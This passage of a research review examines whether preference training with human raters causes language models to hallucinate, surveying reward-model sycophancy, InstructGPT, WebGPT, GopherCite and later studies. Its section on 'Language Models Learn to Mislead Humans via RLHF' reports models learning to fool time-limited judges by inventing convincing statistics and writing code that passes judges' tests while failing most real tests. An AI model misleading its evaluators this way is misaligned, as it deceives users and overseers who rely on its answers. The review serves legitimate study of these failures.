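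Human crowdworkers also usually chose the correction that came with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Sharma and colleagues had barred them from using the internet, so their mistakes reflect their ability to judge the facts more than their preferences.

Sharma and colleagues came closest to pointing out errors when they added to the reward model's input a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers. With no further training, the reward model then chose truthful answers more often, so its usual scores had been giving truth less weight than they could. But the improvement was modest. On the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred a truthful one, and the prompted version remained much closer to the ordinary one. Most of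 this gap therefore seems to come from an inability to recognise the truth, although a prompt may not bring out everything a reward model has learned.

Human preferences seem to encourage sycophancy only weakly. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets and found that preferred answers were somewhat more agreeable on average, but ties were common, and the preference for agreement was often largest where agreeing was appropriate.

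### Newer reward models

Developers have known about the preference for length for years, and some newer reward models no longer have it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on mathematics answers that the researchers shortened or lengthened while keeping them correct. An older reward model gave wordy answers higher scores, but the best current ones sometimes penalised them. Other biases remain, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists preferences for extra paragraphs, bold text and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!".

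Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small assistant model, by reinforcement learning with a recent reward model and subtracted points for each token. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open trivia questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Length and confidence both help an answer score well, so once longer answers no longer scored better, training pushed the model further towards confidence.

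Without the length penalty, the same training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. This counts against the claim that RLHF always makes models more confident and less accurate, though the model's earlier assistant training may have already taught it those habits. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published attempts to correct biases in preference training and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting the problem elsewhere. They recommend measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the trained model's own answers, because a reward model can pass every test on existing answers and still train a new model to make confident mistakes.

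## Errors against a supplied text and errors about the world

Comparing the two kinds of hallucination is a first test of the verification-failure view. If the view is right, training on raters' preferences should remove most closed-domain errors, which a rater can catch by reading the supplied text, but leave many open-domain errors.

### InstructGPT before and after human feedback

Ouyang and colleagues measured closed-domain hallucination on tasks that OpenAI's customers had submitted, such as summarising an article or answering questions about one. The judges belonged to the same team of contractors that had written the fine-tuning examples and ranked answers for the reward model. They found made-up information in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's.

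One of the paper's samples shows these errors. The prompt supplies a news passage about American unemployment and asks for one positive and one negative trend. GPT-3 continued the article instead, adding new statistics and a quotation from an economist. InstructGPT wrote two bullet points, as asked, but the first suggested recent job gains were larger than earlier ones, when the passage said gains had slowed. The contractor who wrote an example answer also miscopied a figure, giving 860,000 jobless claims instead of 866,000.

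Part of InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 therefore comes from attempting the task at all. Ouyang and colleagues add that customers wrote the test prompts for use with earlier InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Isolating the effect of the raters' preferences requires comparing InstructGPT with a model that had only supervised fine-tuning.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced the models, includes a similar comparison. Its figures, which combine several model sizes, put the hallucination rate at 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the fine-tuned model and 17.2% for InstructGPT. The paper's rate for InstructGPT is 21%, and neither document explains the difference. The paper tested two versions of the RLHF model, so the figures may describe different ones. On either figure, the rate more than doubled between fine-tuning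 and RLHF.

This result shows RLHF making hallucination worse at one step in training, on closed-domain tasks, in one family of models from 2022. Training as a whole cut the rate by about half. Commentators often cite the result as evidence that RLHF makes hallucination worse in general, but it does not cover open-domain errors, and the paper's own table of test results mostly shows the opposite for those.

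The next table gives some of these results for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters. TruthfulQA has 817 short questions designed to catch models that repeat common myths, such as the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack. An answer of "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. In SQuADv2 and QuAC, the model answers questions about a passage and should say so if the passage does not contain the answer. Their scores measure how much the wording of the model's answer overlaps with that of the correct answer. Of the two RLHF versions, InstructGPT is the one for which OpenAI mixed ordinary pretraining text into reinforcement learning, to preserve the model's earlier skills.

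| Test | GPT-3 | Fine-tuned only | RLHF without pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: true | 28.4% | 51.5% | 75.5% | 71.2% |
| TruthfulQA: true and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| TruthfulQA, told not to comment unless certain: true | 43.8% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 61.0% |
| TruthfulQA, told not to comment unless certain: true and informative | 24.2% | 20.6% | 58.8% | 31.5% |
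| SQuADv2 (no examples in the prompt) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| QuAC (no examples in the prompt) | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 41.6 |

Without the instruction about certainty, the fine-tuned model gave true answers about half the time, but nearly half of those were uninformative. Both RLHF versions gave far more answers that were both true and informative. From fine-tuning to RLHF, open-domain errors of this kind fell while closed-domain errors rose, the opposite of what the verification-failure view predicts.

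A trained model scored the TruthfulQA answers, and two of the benchmark's creators pointed out to Ouyang and colleagues that these automatic scores overstated the gains from RLHF. Human judges found a smaller, though still significant, improvement over GPT-3. The results also depend on the wording of the prompt. When told not to comment unless certain, InstructGPT gave false answers 39% of the time and the fine-tuned model only 15%. The other RLHF version gave false answers less than 6% of the time, so the choice of text to mix into training had a larger effect here than RLHF itself.

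TruthfulQA's questions are also easy for raters to check. Many people know that coughing does not stop a heart attack, and anyone can look it up. A defender of the verification-failure view could reply that raters removed these errors because they could check them. Raters can also reward caution without knowing the answer. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to favour answers that admitted uncertainty, and suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions.

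### Why checkable errors increased

The rise in closed-domain errors is harder to explain by raters' inability to check facts, because the contractors could check these answers against the supplied text and found the errors when asked about them directly. The instruction to put helpfulness first during training may have caused the rise, since the contractors may still have judged a summary with an invented detail to be the more helpful one.

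The reward model, which stands in for the raters during training, may also have failed to learn to detect the errors that the contractors noticed. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to score answers from a 175-billion-parameter chat model, partly because larger reward models were unstable in training. Comparing a summary with its source takes some reading skill, and a much smaller network could miss errors that a person would catch.

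The detail-preference view offers a simpler account. If raters liked fuller answers, reinforcement learning would have encouraged InstructGPT to write more than the source supported. The fine-tuned model may have had a low error rate because it wrote little. On a separate test of toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it gave very short or degenerate answers. They did not report the length of the closed-domain answers, so this explanation is plausible but untested. The model trained by RLHF without pretraining text had lower reading scores, which would also fit, since longer answers overlap less with a short correct one. But because length alone could lower the scores, they do not show that the model invented more.

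The contractors' counts may also be too low. The same group ranked answers in training and counted errors afterwards, so they would probably have missed the same types of error both times. If RLHF had taught the model to make such errors, the true rise in errors would be larger than the measured one. Testing this would require someone with more time to recheck the answers.

### GPT-4's gains on both kinds of error

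GPT-4, released in 2023, seems at first to fit the prediction better. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI states that the model scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding open-domain hallucinations and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones.

However, the company trained against the two kinds of error in different ways. For open-domain errors, OpenAI trained its reward models on ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false, along with additional labelled comparisons. For closed-domain errors, it had GPT-4 generate synthetic training data in several steps. The larger gain therefore came on closed-domain errors, where a language model produced the data. The comparison does not show that human raters caused that gain, since a supplied text makes checking easier for a machine as well as for a person.

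OpenAI also measured the two kinds of error differently. For closed-domain errors, it used GPT-4 as an automatic judge alongside human evaluation, although GPT-4 had also helped to train the model to avoid those errors. The open-domain test used real answers that had already drawn complaints. If many of them came from ChatGPT, the test would have been full of mistakes that GPT-3.5 was known to make, which would exaggerate GPT-4's lead. OpenAI also gives the gains without the underlying rates, so a 29-point gain could mean that closed-domain errors fell from 30% to 1% or from 70% to 41%. And since GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in their pretraining, neither gain measures the effect of preference training alone.

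### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

More recent work gives further evidence that ordinary preference training leaves out useful information about truth. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that adds supervision for factual accuracy, on seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored each response out of ten for factual reliability, and scores below five counted as hallucinations. After standard DPO, the hallucination rate ranged from 8% to 40%. The added supervision lowered it in all seven models, from an average of 22% to 12%. This fits the weaker version of the verification-failure view, but because each response received only one score, we can't tell whether closed-domain or open-domain errors fell more.

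Errors about obscure facts remain common, and some evidence points to pretraining as a cause. *PretrainRL* (2026) found that leading commercial models still did poorly on PopQA, a set of questions, many of them about little-known subjects. The paper's method, which strengthens a model's memory for facts at the start of its training, raised accuracy on factual questions from 19% to 63% for Qwen3-14B and from 13% to 38% for a model with 4 billion parameters. Better memory alone can apparently remove many errors about the world, without any change in the raters.

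Reinforcement learning with little human judgment can have the opposite effect. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared ordinary chat models, such as DeepSeek-V3, with counterparts that had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning or had imitated the long reasoning of such models. The reasoning models had much higher hallucination rates on three benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. Because the paper compared finished models, the comparison does not establish which training step caused the difference.

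Closed-domain errors have not disappeared either. Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan his mentor had returned to. The model named Eihei-ji, which the paragraphs did not mention. This counts as a closed-domain hallucination even if the answer is true. Greater knowledge of the world can increase closed-domain errors while reducing open-domain ones, because it gives a model more to add to a text.

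*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (October 2026) studies errors in summaries at each stage of training. It compares how faithfully models summarise sources that confirm a position and sources that oppose it. The paper attributes models' silent departures from the source text to alignment training. If that is right, some closed-domain errors come from what training has taught a model to favour. Neither the verification-failure view nor the knowledge-gap view predicts these errors, because the rater can check the summary and the model has been given the facts.

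The paper's method could also help answer the question about raters. Its researchers generate a varied set of summaries with the final model, then measure how strongly earlier versions of the model prefer the faithful summaries to the unfaithful ones. Because the text stays the same, any change in preference comes from training and not from one version writing longer answers than another. However, since all the summaries come from the final model, an earlier version may prefer a bad summary of a kind it would seldom have written itself.

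### Separating checking from knowledge

Even if a model made fewer closed-domain errors after preference training, as the verification-failure view predicts, the result would be ambiguous. A supplied text helps the rater check the answer, but it also gives the model the facts, so the knowledge-gap view predicts fewer errors too.

The table separates these two effects, with an example for each combination.

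| | A rater can easily check the answer | A rater cannot easily check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the facts | A summary of a short article | A summary of a report too long for the rater to read |
| The model lacks the facts | An obscure date that a quick search would settle | A detail recorded only in a distant archive |

The verification-failure view predicts that preference training will leave or create errors in the right-hand column. The knowledge-gap view predicts errors in the bottom row. Most comparisons of closed-domain and open-domain errors compare the top left cell with something near the bottom right, where both views predict more errors. The other two cells are more informative because the views make different predictions there.

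Long documents would be a good test. Let $h_{\text{SFT}}(L)$ be the share of summaries with unsupported claims after supervised fine-tuning, for documents of length $L$, and $h_{\text{RLHF}}(L)$ the share after RLHF. The effect of preference training at that length is

$$\Delta(L) = h_{\text{RLHF}}(L) - h_{\text{SFT}}(L)$$

If raters' checking matters, $\Delta$ should increase with document length, because raters stop reading the whole document. If missing knowledge is the whole explanation, $\Delta$ should not depend on length, because the facts are in the prompt however long it is. A preference for detail would make $\Delta$ positive even for short documents that raters read in full.

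OpenAI's figures for InstructGPT give a $\Delta$ of about 9 percentage points for short texts. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts longer than 1,000 tokens, and their summarisation prompts averaged 424 tokens, or roughly 320 words. A text of that length takes little more than a minute to read, whereas a report of 100,000 tokens would take about five hours. The positive value at short lengths favours the detail-preference view, or one of the other explanations for the rise, but the data include no long documents, so they cannot show whether poor checking would have added to the problem.

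Zhang and colleagues also note that closed-domain errors are particularly common when the input is long. Subtracting the fine-tuned model's error rate removes the difficulty that existed before preference training, but preference training might itself weaken a model's ability to keep track of a long text, as it lowered the reading scores of one version of InstructGPT. A stricter experiment would hold the documents and the model fixed and vary only how much of the source raters see.

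## What happens when the evaluator can see the evidence

The most direct way to test whether raters cause hallucination is to change only what the evaluator can check. The evaluator is the human rater, reward model or program that gives the reward. Researchers have seldom run this test, because they usually give the evidence to both the language model and the evaluator.

The table sorts the main experiments by who had the evidence. WebGPT, GopherCite and Sparrow are systems from 2021 and 2022 that showed raters quotations from web pages. The story and programming tasks come from a 2024 study and a 2025 re-examination of it, and the picture questions from a 2026 study of models that read images.

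| | The model has the evidence | The model lacks the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator has the evidence | WebGPT, GopherCite and Sparrow; story questions with the whole story; picture questions | Biographies that Llama 2 7B wrote from memory, with training labels checked against sources |
| The evaluator lacks the evidence | Programming problems scored on two easy tests | Story questions with most of the story cut off |

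Comparing the two cells in the left-hand column shows what the evaluator's evidence contributes. The biographies come from Kang and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to raise the share of true facts even though the model had no sources to read.

### Raters who see quotations

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model searched Bing, followed links and saved passages as references, then wrote an answer about a paragraph long. Raters compared pairs of answers with the references beside them. The references were meant to spare raters from doing their own research, which often takes expertise even with a search engine. The researchers argued that judging whether a passage supports a claim is much easier than doing that research, and that raters agree more often when they judge this way.

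The reward model learned from about 16,000 of these comparisons. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers to those of people who had used the same browser 56% of the time, and to single answers from the same model without the reward model 68% of the time. Both versions could search the web, so the gain over single answers came from the raters' judgments, although 64 attempts also gave the model more chances to find good pages.

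Raters' preferences do not directly measure accuracy, even when the raters can see references. Nakano and colleagues did not measure hallucinations in the long answers directly because their raters struggled to spot subtle ones, even with references. The errors they did notice were mostly mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources. Singhal and colleagues found that raters in these same comparisons still slightly preferred longer answers.

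*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) directly measures how often the evidence backs the answers given by DeepMind's GopherCite. DeepMind fine-tuned this 280-billion-parameter model to follow each claim with a quotation from a page found through Google. While the model was quoting, the software let it write only text that appeared word for word in the page, so it could not invent a quotation.

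Raters saw a question and two answers, each split into a claim and a quotation. They marked an answer plausible if it was a sensible reply to the question, and supported if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Menick and colleagues told them to mark an answer unsupported if they knew it was false. The raters then chose the better answer. The researchers kept only raters who had agreed with them on 85% of a test set, and collected about 33,000 rated pairs. The reward model's input included the chosen quotation but not the full pages, so it scored answers on the same evidence the raters had.

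The next table shows how often raters found an answer both supported and plausible. The short questions came from Google searches, and the explanatory ones came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. With 115 short questions and 121 explanatory ones, each figure has a margin of error of 6 to 8 percentage points.

| System | Short factual questions | Explanatory questions |
|---|---|---|
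| Supervised fine-tuning, first answer | 50% | 36% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 61% | 46% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best of 64 answers by reward score | 80% | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 answers (16 for explanatory questions) | 75% | 67% |
| Human-written answer with a human-chosen passage | 84% | Not available |

Every version of the model in the table read Google results, so the gains over supervised fine-tuning came from the raters' judgments. But raters both trained the system and scored it, so a system that had learned to impress them would also have scored well. One check suggests that they did read the quotations. They accepted only 3.5% of correct answers when the evidence was a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, and 19% when it was the article's first sentence.

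In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) had raters compare replies from Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, and showed them the evidence behind the factual ones. The evidence supported Sparrow's answers to factual questions 78% of the time.

These results fit the view that language models hallucinate because raters cannot check facts, but they do not show how much worse the systems would have been if raters had seen no evidence. To measure that, the researchers would have had to train a second model on judgments from raters who saw the same answers without the quotations.

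### Letting the system decline

Menick and colleagues trained GopherCite to answer every question, then added a way to abstain. If the reward model scored the best available answer below a threshold, the system replied "I don't know". Raters found 80% of its answers to the short factual questions supported and plausible when it attempted all of them, and more than 90% when it attempted only 70% of them. The figure for the explanatory questions rose from 67% to more than 80%.

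The cautious system's gains came with fewer good answers. For every 100 short questions, the full system gave 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. The cautious system gave about 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, and declined 30 questions. It avoided 13 bad answers but gave up 17 good ones, so declining is worthwhile only if a bad answer does at least 1.3 times as much harm as a good one does good. On the explanatory questions, it avoided about 19 bad answers and gave up 11 good ones, so declining is worthwhile even if a bad answer does only about 0.6 times as much harm as a good one does good.

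On a benchmark that counts only right answers, declining to answer would lower the score in both cases, as the guessing-incentive view emphasises. But the experiment also shows that judgements from raters who can check answers are useful for deciding when to abstain. The reward model trained on those judgements could predict fairly well which of the system's answers were likely to fail, even though nobody had trained it to recognise ignorance.

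### Supported and still false

A quotation can support a false answer. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common myths, and found no improvement in truthfulness. The system used whatever pages Google returned, with no check on their reliability. A page about a fictional world can support a claim that is untrue in the real one, and a rater who follows the instructions will approve that claim unless they already know it is false.

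WebGPT did improve on the same benchmark. Human judges rated 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative, and it beat GPT-3 on both measures. Nakano and colleagues credit Bing's filtering and their instructions to raters to value trustworthy sources. That may explain why WebGPT gained and GopherCite did not, though the two projects differed in many other ways. WebGPT still sometimes chose bad sources. For example, when asked whether dreaming of doing something and making a wish will bring success, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

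A more serious problem is that the model chooses the evidence. Raters approve of answers whose references look convincing, so training rewards the model for finding convincing passages, whether or not they represent the evidence fairly. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which tended to accept whatever a question assumed. As in Lang and colleagues' theorem about partial views, the rater still sees only part of what matters, but here the model selects that part. Nakano and colleagues suggested debate as a remedy, with models trained to find evidence both for and against a claim.

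Nakano and colleagues warned that citations make WebGPT's answers look more authoritative to users, who may then rely on those answers too much. WebGPT made false statements less often than GPT-3, but readers had less reason to suspect the ones that remained.

### Feedback after the consequences

Raters can also get evidence by rating later. Suppose a shopping assistant tells a customer that a television has a feature it lacks. The customer may be delighted if asked to rate the conversation immediately, but will not be if asked after the television arrives.

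Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that ordinary RLHF asks raters to predict how an answer will turn out, and that models learn to exploit bad predictions. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, simulates what might follow from an answer and then asks for feedback in light of it. They trained models on this simulated feedback by reinforcement learning and by DPO. In an online study, people achieved their goals more often and were more satisfied with these models than with models trained by ordinary RLHF.

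Hindsight moves an evaluator from the bottom row of the table to the top only when a false claim has consequences that someone notices. Few people would discover that a chatbot had given the wrong year for a medieval battle. Simulated consequences also depend on the facts available to the simulator. For example, a simulated customer can be disappointed by a missing feature only if the simulation includes the fact that it is missing.

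### Judges with three minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when training rewards answers that merely look correct. It uses two tasks whose right answers could be established independently.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. They trained Llama 2 7B to choose an option and argue for it, using two different reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from users' general preferences between chatbot answers on the website ChatBotArena.

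The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of them. Wen and colleagues lacked enough human judgments to train a reward model, so they watched how people check programs and found that participants wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded DeepSeek-Coder 7B, a 2023 programming model, whenever its program passed the two easiest tests. This reward agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another.

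Human judges then evaluated answers from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which was which. For the stories, Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and gave them three minutes per question with the passage on the screen. For the programs, they hired ten students who knew Python, gave them ten minutes and let them run their own tests. The readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, so they had a reason to judge accuracy rather than pick answers they liked.

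| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in judges' approval (percentage points) | Judges' overall error rate, before / after | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% / 58.5% | 41.0% / 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% / 48.2% | 46.7% / 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% / 45.7% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

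Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, the judges ended up wrong more often than chance. The last column includes only questions that both versions of the model answered wrongly, so the rise does not come from the model failing on different questions after training.

The rate at which judges caught false answers, $d$ in the toy model of detection, fell from 59% to 35% in the first row, from 53% to 30% in the second and from 70% to 52% in the third, as the stronger version of the verification-failure view predicts. The judges were still trying, since the readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote more tests for them.

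The judges' comments help to explain the decline. Both versions of the story model invented evidence, but the trained version's was convincing, while the earlier version's was sometimes nonsensical. When asked about the effects of open-access publishing, the trained version made up economic statistics, and one judge cited them as a reason to agree. It also contradicted itself less. The programming model learned to write code that was harder to read but passed the judges' tests. One judge was certain that a program was correct after it passed the judge's four tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set.

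### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, had planned to build on this work. When they reran the story task, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The model supplied as the starting point already answered B on 88.5% of questions. The researchers went through the code to find out why.

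They found that the software cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average story's length, before showing it to the answering model. They asked GPT-4o whether each shortened story still contained enough information to settle the question, and for about 87% of questions it said no. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the answering model's argument, so they could not check the argument against the story. The paper's appendix lists no story among the reward model's inputs, but it also lists none among the answering model's inputs, and that model did see the beginning of each story.

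Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 7B with the newer Llama 3.1 8B, which can read much longer texts, and rewrote the prompts so that the model reasoned before choosing an answer. They used the general reward model trained on chatbot preferences. With these three changes, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. In the original setup, accuracy had ended at about 50%.

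The researchers also kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy was then barely above chance, but it did not fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen when they ran the original code. Either the newer model or the revised prompts were enough to prevent the fall, but they did not test which.

#### The reply, and what nobody repeated

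According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team considers the flaws in the reward models part of the design. A reward model that never sees the source represents a real rater who doesn't have time to check a long source against every answer. The team adds that widely used training software often shortens texts, and that they never prompted the language model to deceive or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

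The reply describes the raters reasonably well. Reading 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour, so the human judges in the study could have read only about a fifth of each passage in three minutes. But it does not justify giving the model a cut version of the story, because a chatbot that answers questions about a document has normally received the document. The original setup was closer to open-domain hallucination, where the model does not know the answer and the rater cannot check it. Every answer also had to be A or B, so a model that did not know the answer could not abstain and could increase its reward only by arguing better.

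Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would find the retrained model's wrong answers more convincing than before. They define reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls. Wen and colleagues' main claim is that human approval rises while accuracy stays about the same, and the rerun with shortened stories does not rule that out. The rerun also covers only one of the three setups. Chandna and colleagues found that the software had cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, and they suspect that this and a limit on program length encouraged dense code, but they did not retrain the programming model. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute how much the experiment reveals about ordinary RLHF.

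### The evaluator's evidence or the model's

Both sides agree that an evaluator who cannot see the source cannot reward accuracy, and the rise to 72% shows that one who can see it trains accuracy. But the retraining gave the story to both the model and the reward model, so some of the improvement must come from the model having something to read. The run with shortened stories cannot separate these effects, because if 87% of stories lack the needed information, a model that answers perfectly on the rest and guesses otherwise will be right about 57% of the time, however good its evaluator is. Giving the whole story to the model but not to the reward model would help separate them.

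The programming task comes closer to that comparison, through a control that Wen and colleagues report in an appendix. They trained the model a second time with an accurate reward, given only if the program passed every test. The share of correct programs rose, and the judges' acceptance of wrong programs increased much less than under the two-test reward. The control seems to change only the evaluator. It probably kept the same limits on the length of problems and programs, in which case those limits cannot explain the difference between the two runs. The human judgments in the control cover only 160 of the 250 problems, but this is the best evidence in the left-hand column of the table that the evaluator's knowledge matters in its own right.

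The same control on the stories rewarded the model only for choosing the correct option. Accuracy rose there too, but the arguments became less convincing because the reward did not depend on them, and judges often answered that they were unsure. Training with an accurate evaluator can therefore make a model right more often without making it easier for people to see that it is right.

The judges' mistakes also help to separate the verification-failure view from the detail-preference view. Wen and colleagues asked judges whether answers were correct, not which ones they liked, and paid them more for getting it right, yet the judges accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. They seem to have been unable to check the answers in the time available. The invented statistics suggest that detail contributed by making wrong answers more believable.

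Evidence can partly make up for a weaker evaluator. *ContextRL* (2026) tested whether reward models could catch answers from image-and-text models that were correct but relied on flawed reasoning. They caught more of these answers when the prompt included reference information, such as a full solution. With enough of this information, smaller reward models judged about as accurately as larger ones. Training can also replace human raters with a comparison of the model's claims against retrieved sources, but this raises separate problems.

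### Errors that people miss in pictures

In the story task, the judges had the evidence but not the time to read it. People can look at a picture in a moment, yet they still miss some false claims about pictures. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of these errors and a training method to address them.

Their dataset contains 2,728 questions and claims about images. Each item went to five volunteers, who had 20 seconds to judge whether the claim matched the image. The researchers called a false claim obvious if at least 80% of the volunteers caught it, and elusive if 40% or fewer did, or if 60% did but typically took more than 12 seconds. For a photograph of a boy and a goose, all the volunteers rejected a claim that it showed a toy gun, but only 40% noticed the error when a claim described the boy's pacifier as a blue candy. The dataset has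 1,114 obvious items, 715 elusive ones and 899 with no hallucination.

The usual reward in this kind of training is simply whether the answer is correct, judged here by a separate model that sees the image and a reference answer. Pang and colleagues added a penalty that grows with how often people miss the error:

$$R = C - \frac{\lambda}{p_H}\,(1-a)\,(1-C)$$

Here $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $a$ is the share of people who judged the item correctly, and $p_H$ is the share of training items with human judgments. The penalty weight $\lambda$ rises when the model's hard-to-check errors exceed a set limit and falls when they drop below it. $\lambda/p_H$ starts at 0.5, so a wrong answer about the pacifier initially scores −0.3 and one about the toy gun scores 0. A correct answer to either scores 1.

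Pang and colleagues trained three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The new reward raised accuracy on elusive items by 5.8 to 9.7 percentage points over rewarding correctness alone. They also ran a blinded study of how easily people notice the remaining errors of the largest model, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B. Each version of the model described the same images, and the researchers picked 100 sentences with errors from each. Ten participants then judged whether each sentence matched its image.

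| Result for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Before training | Trained on correctness alone | Trained with the new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on obvious items | 53.4% | 80.6% | 82.0% |
| Accuracy on elusive items | 32.7% | 56.8% | 65.1% |
| Errors that participants caught | 70.0% | 60.0% | 77.2% |
| Average time per judgment | 12.4 seconds | 13.2 seconds | 11.8 seconds |

Training on correctness alone made the model much more accurate, but participants caught fewer of its remaining errors. Even a reward that marks every error accurately can therefore leave errors that people find harder to spot. Training removed 58% of the model's errors on obvious items but only 36% of those on elusive ones, so a larger share of the remaining errors were elusive. This could explain the result without the model having learned to mislead anyone.

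The new reward removed 61% of errors on obvious items and 48% on elusive ones, so from the same sorting effect we would expect the remaining errors to be harder to catch than the original model's. Instead, participants caught more of them. This may be because the writing prompt told each model to make bold inferences about unclear details, and the results on the test questions may not carry over to such descriptions. The study is small, with ten participants and one model.

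The first column of the table matters most for the question about raters. It shows that, before this training began, the model already did much worse on the items that people find hard to check. Some claims are hard for people and models for the same reason, such as a detail that is too small or blurred to make out. Errors can therefore be more common on hard-to-check claims even if no rater ever rewarded them.

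The new reward also requires more information than ordinary raters supply. Someone has to know the right answer to every question, and several people have to judge each claim before the researchers can tell which errors people tend to miss.

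## What happens when no human rater gives the reward

If language models hallucinated mainly because raters could not check facts, replacing the raters with a reliable checker should remove most of the errors. Developers already train models on mathematics and code without human raters, and researchers have tried the same with facts.

### Rewards from automatic fact-checking

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, left human raters out because fact-checking by hand is slow. They note that professional checkers had needed about nine minutes per model-written biography, and that checking 505 of them had cost about $2,000. They had Llama 7B write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. A program split each biography into claims and checked the claims against Wikipedia. In every pair, it marked the biography with the larger share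 of supported claims as preferred. They then trained the model on these preferences with DPO. They did the same with answers to questions about 150 medical conditions.

The trained model's share of false claims was 58% lower on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions than that of Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had trained on human preferences. This comparison favours the method, because the new model was trained on the kinds of question in the test, while Llama 2 Chat is a general assistant. The same type of checker also provided both the training signal and the test scores. It is fairer to compare the trained model with the supervised fine-tuned model it started from. The trained model stated more true facts and fewer false ones, so it had not become more accurate just by saying less.

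In a second version, Tian and colleagues scored claims without using a source. They turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers from Llama 7B, and used the share of answers that agreed with the most common one as the score. This version also produced a larger share of true claims than RLHF did. The model evidently had some information about which of its claims were doubtful that training on human preferences had not fully used.

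A single score for a whole biography rewards its false claims along with its true ones. Wen, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, scored each claim separately in a method called RLFH. A language model extracts the claims from an answer, compares each with retrieved Wikipedia passages, and rates its usefulness from 1 to 5. The method adds points for true claims and subtracts them for false or unverifiable ones, with larger amounts for important claims. It assigns these points to the words that made the claim. A second reward, for informativeness, stops the model from scoring well by refusing most questions or writing almost nothing.

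They trained Vicuna 7B, an open chat model from 2023, on HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. The table shows the results on HotpotQA and on two sets of prompts that the model had not trained on.

| Prompts | True / false claims per answer, before | True / false claims per answer, after | Share of prompts answered, before / after | FActScore, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
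| HotpotQA | 7.4 / 6.3 | 13.1 / 8.3 | 91% / 65% | 56.9 / 65.5 |
| SQuADv2 | 13.1 / 6.6 | 23.4 / 11.0 | 98% / 95% | 66.9 / 68.3 |
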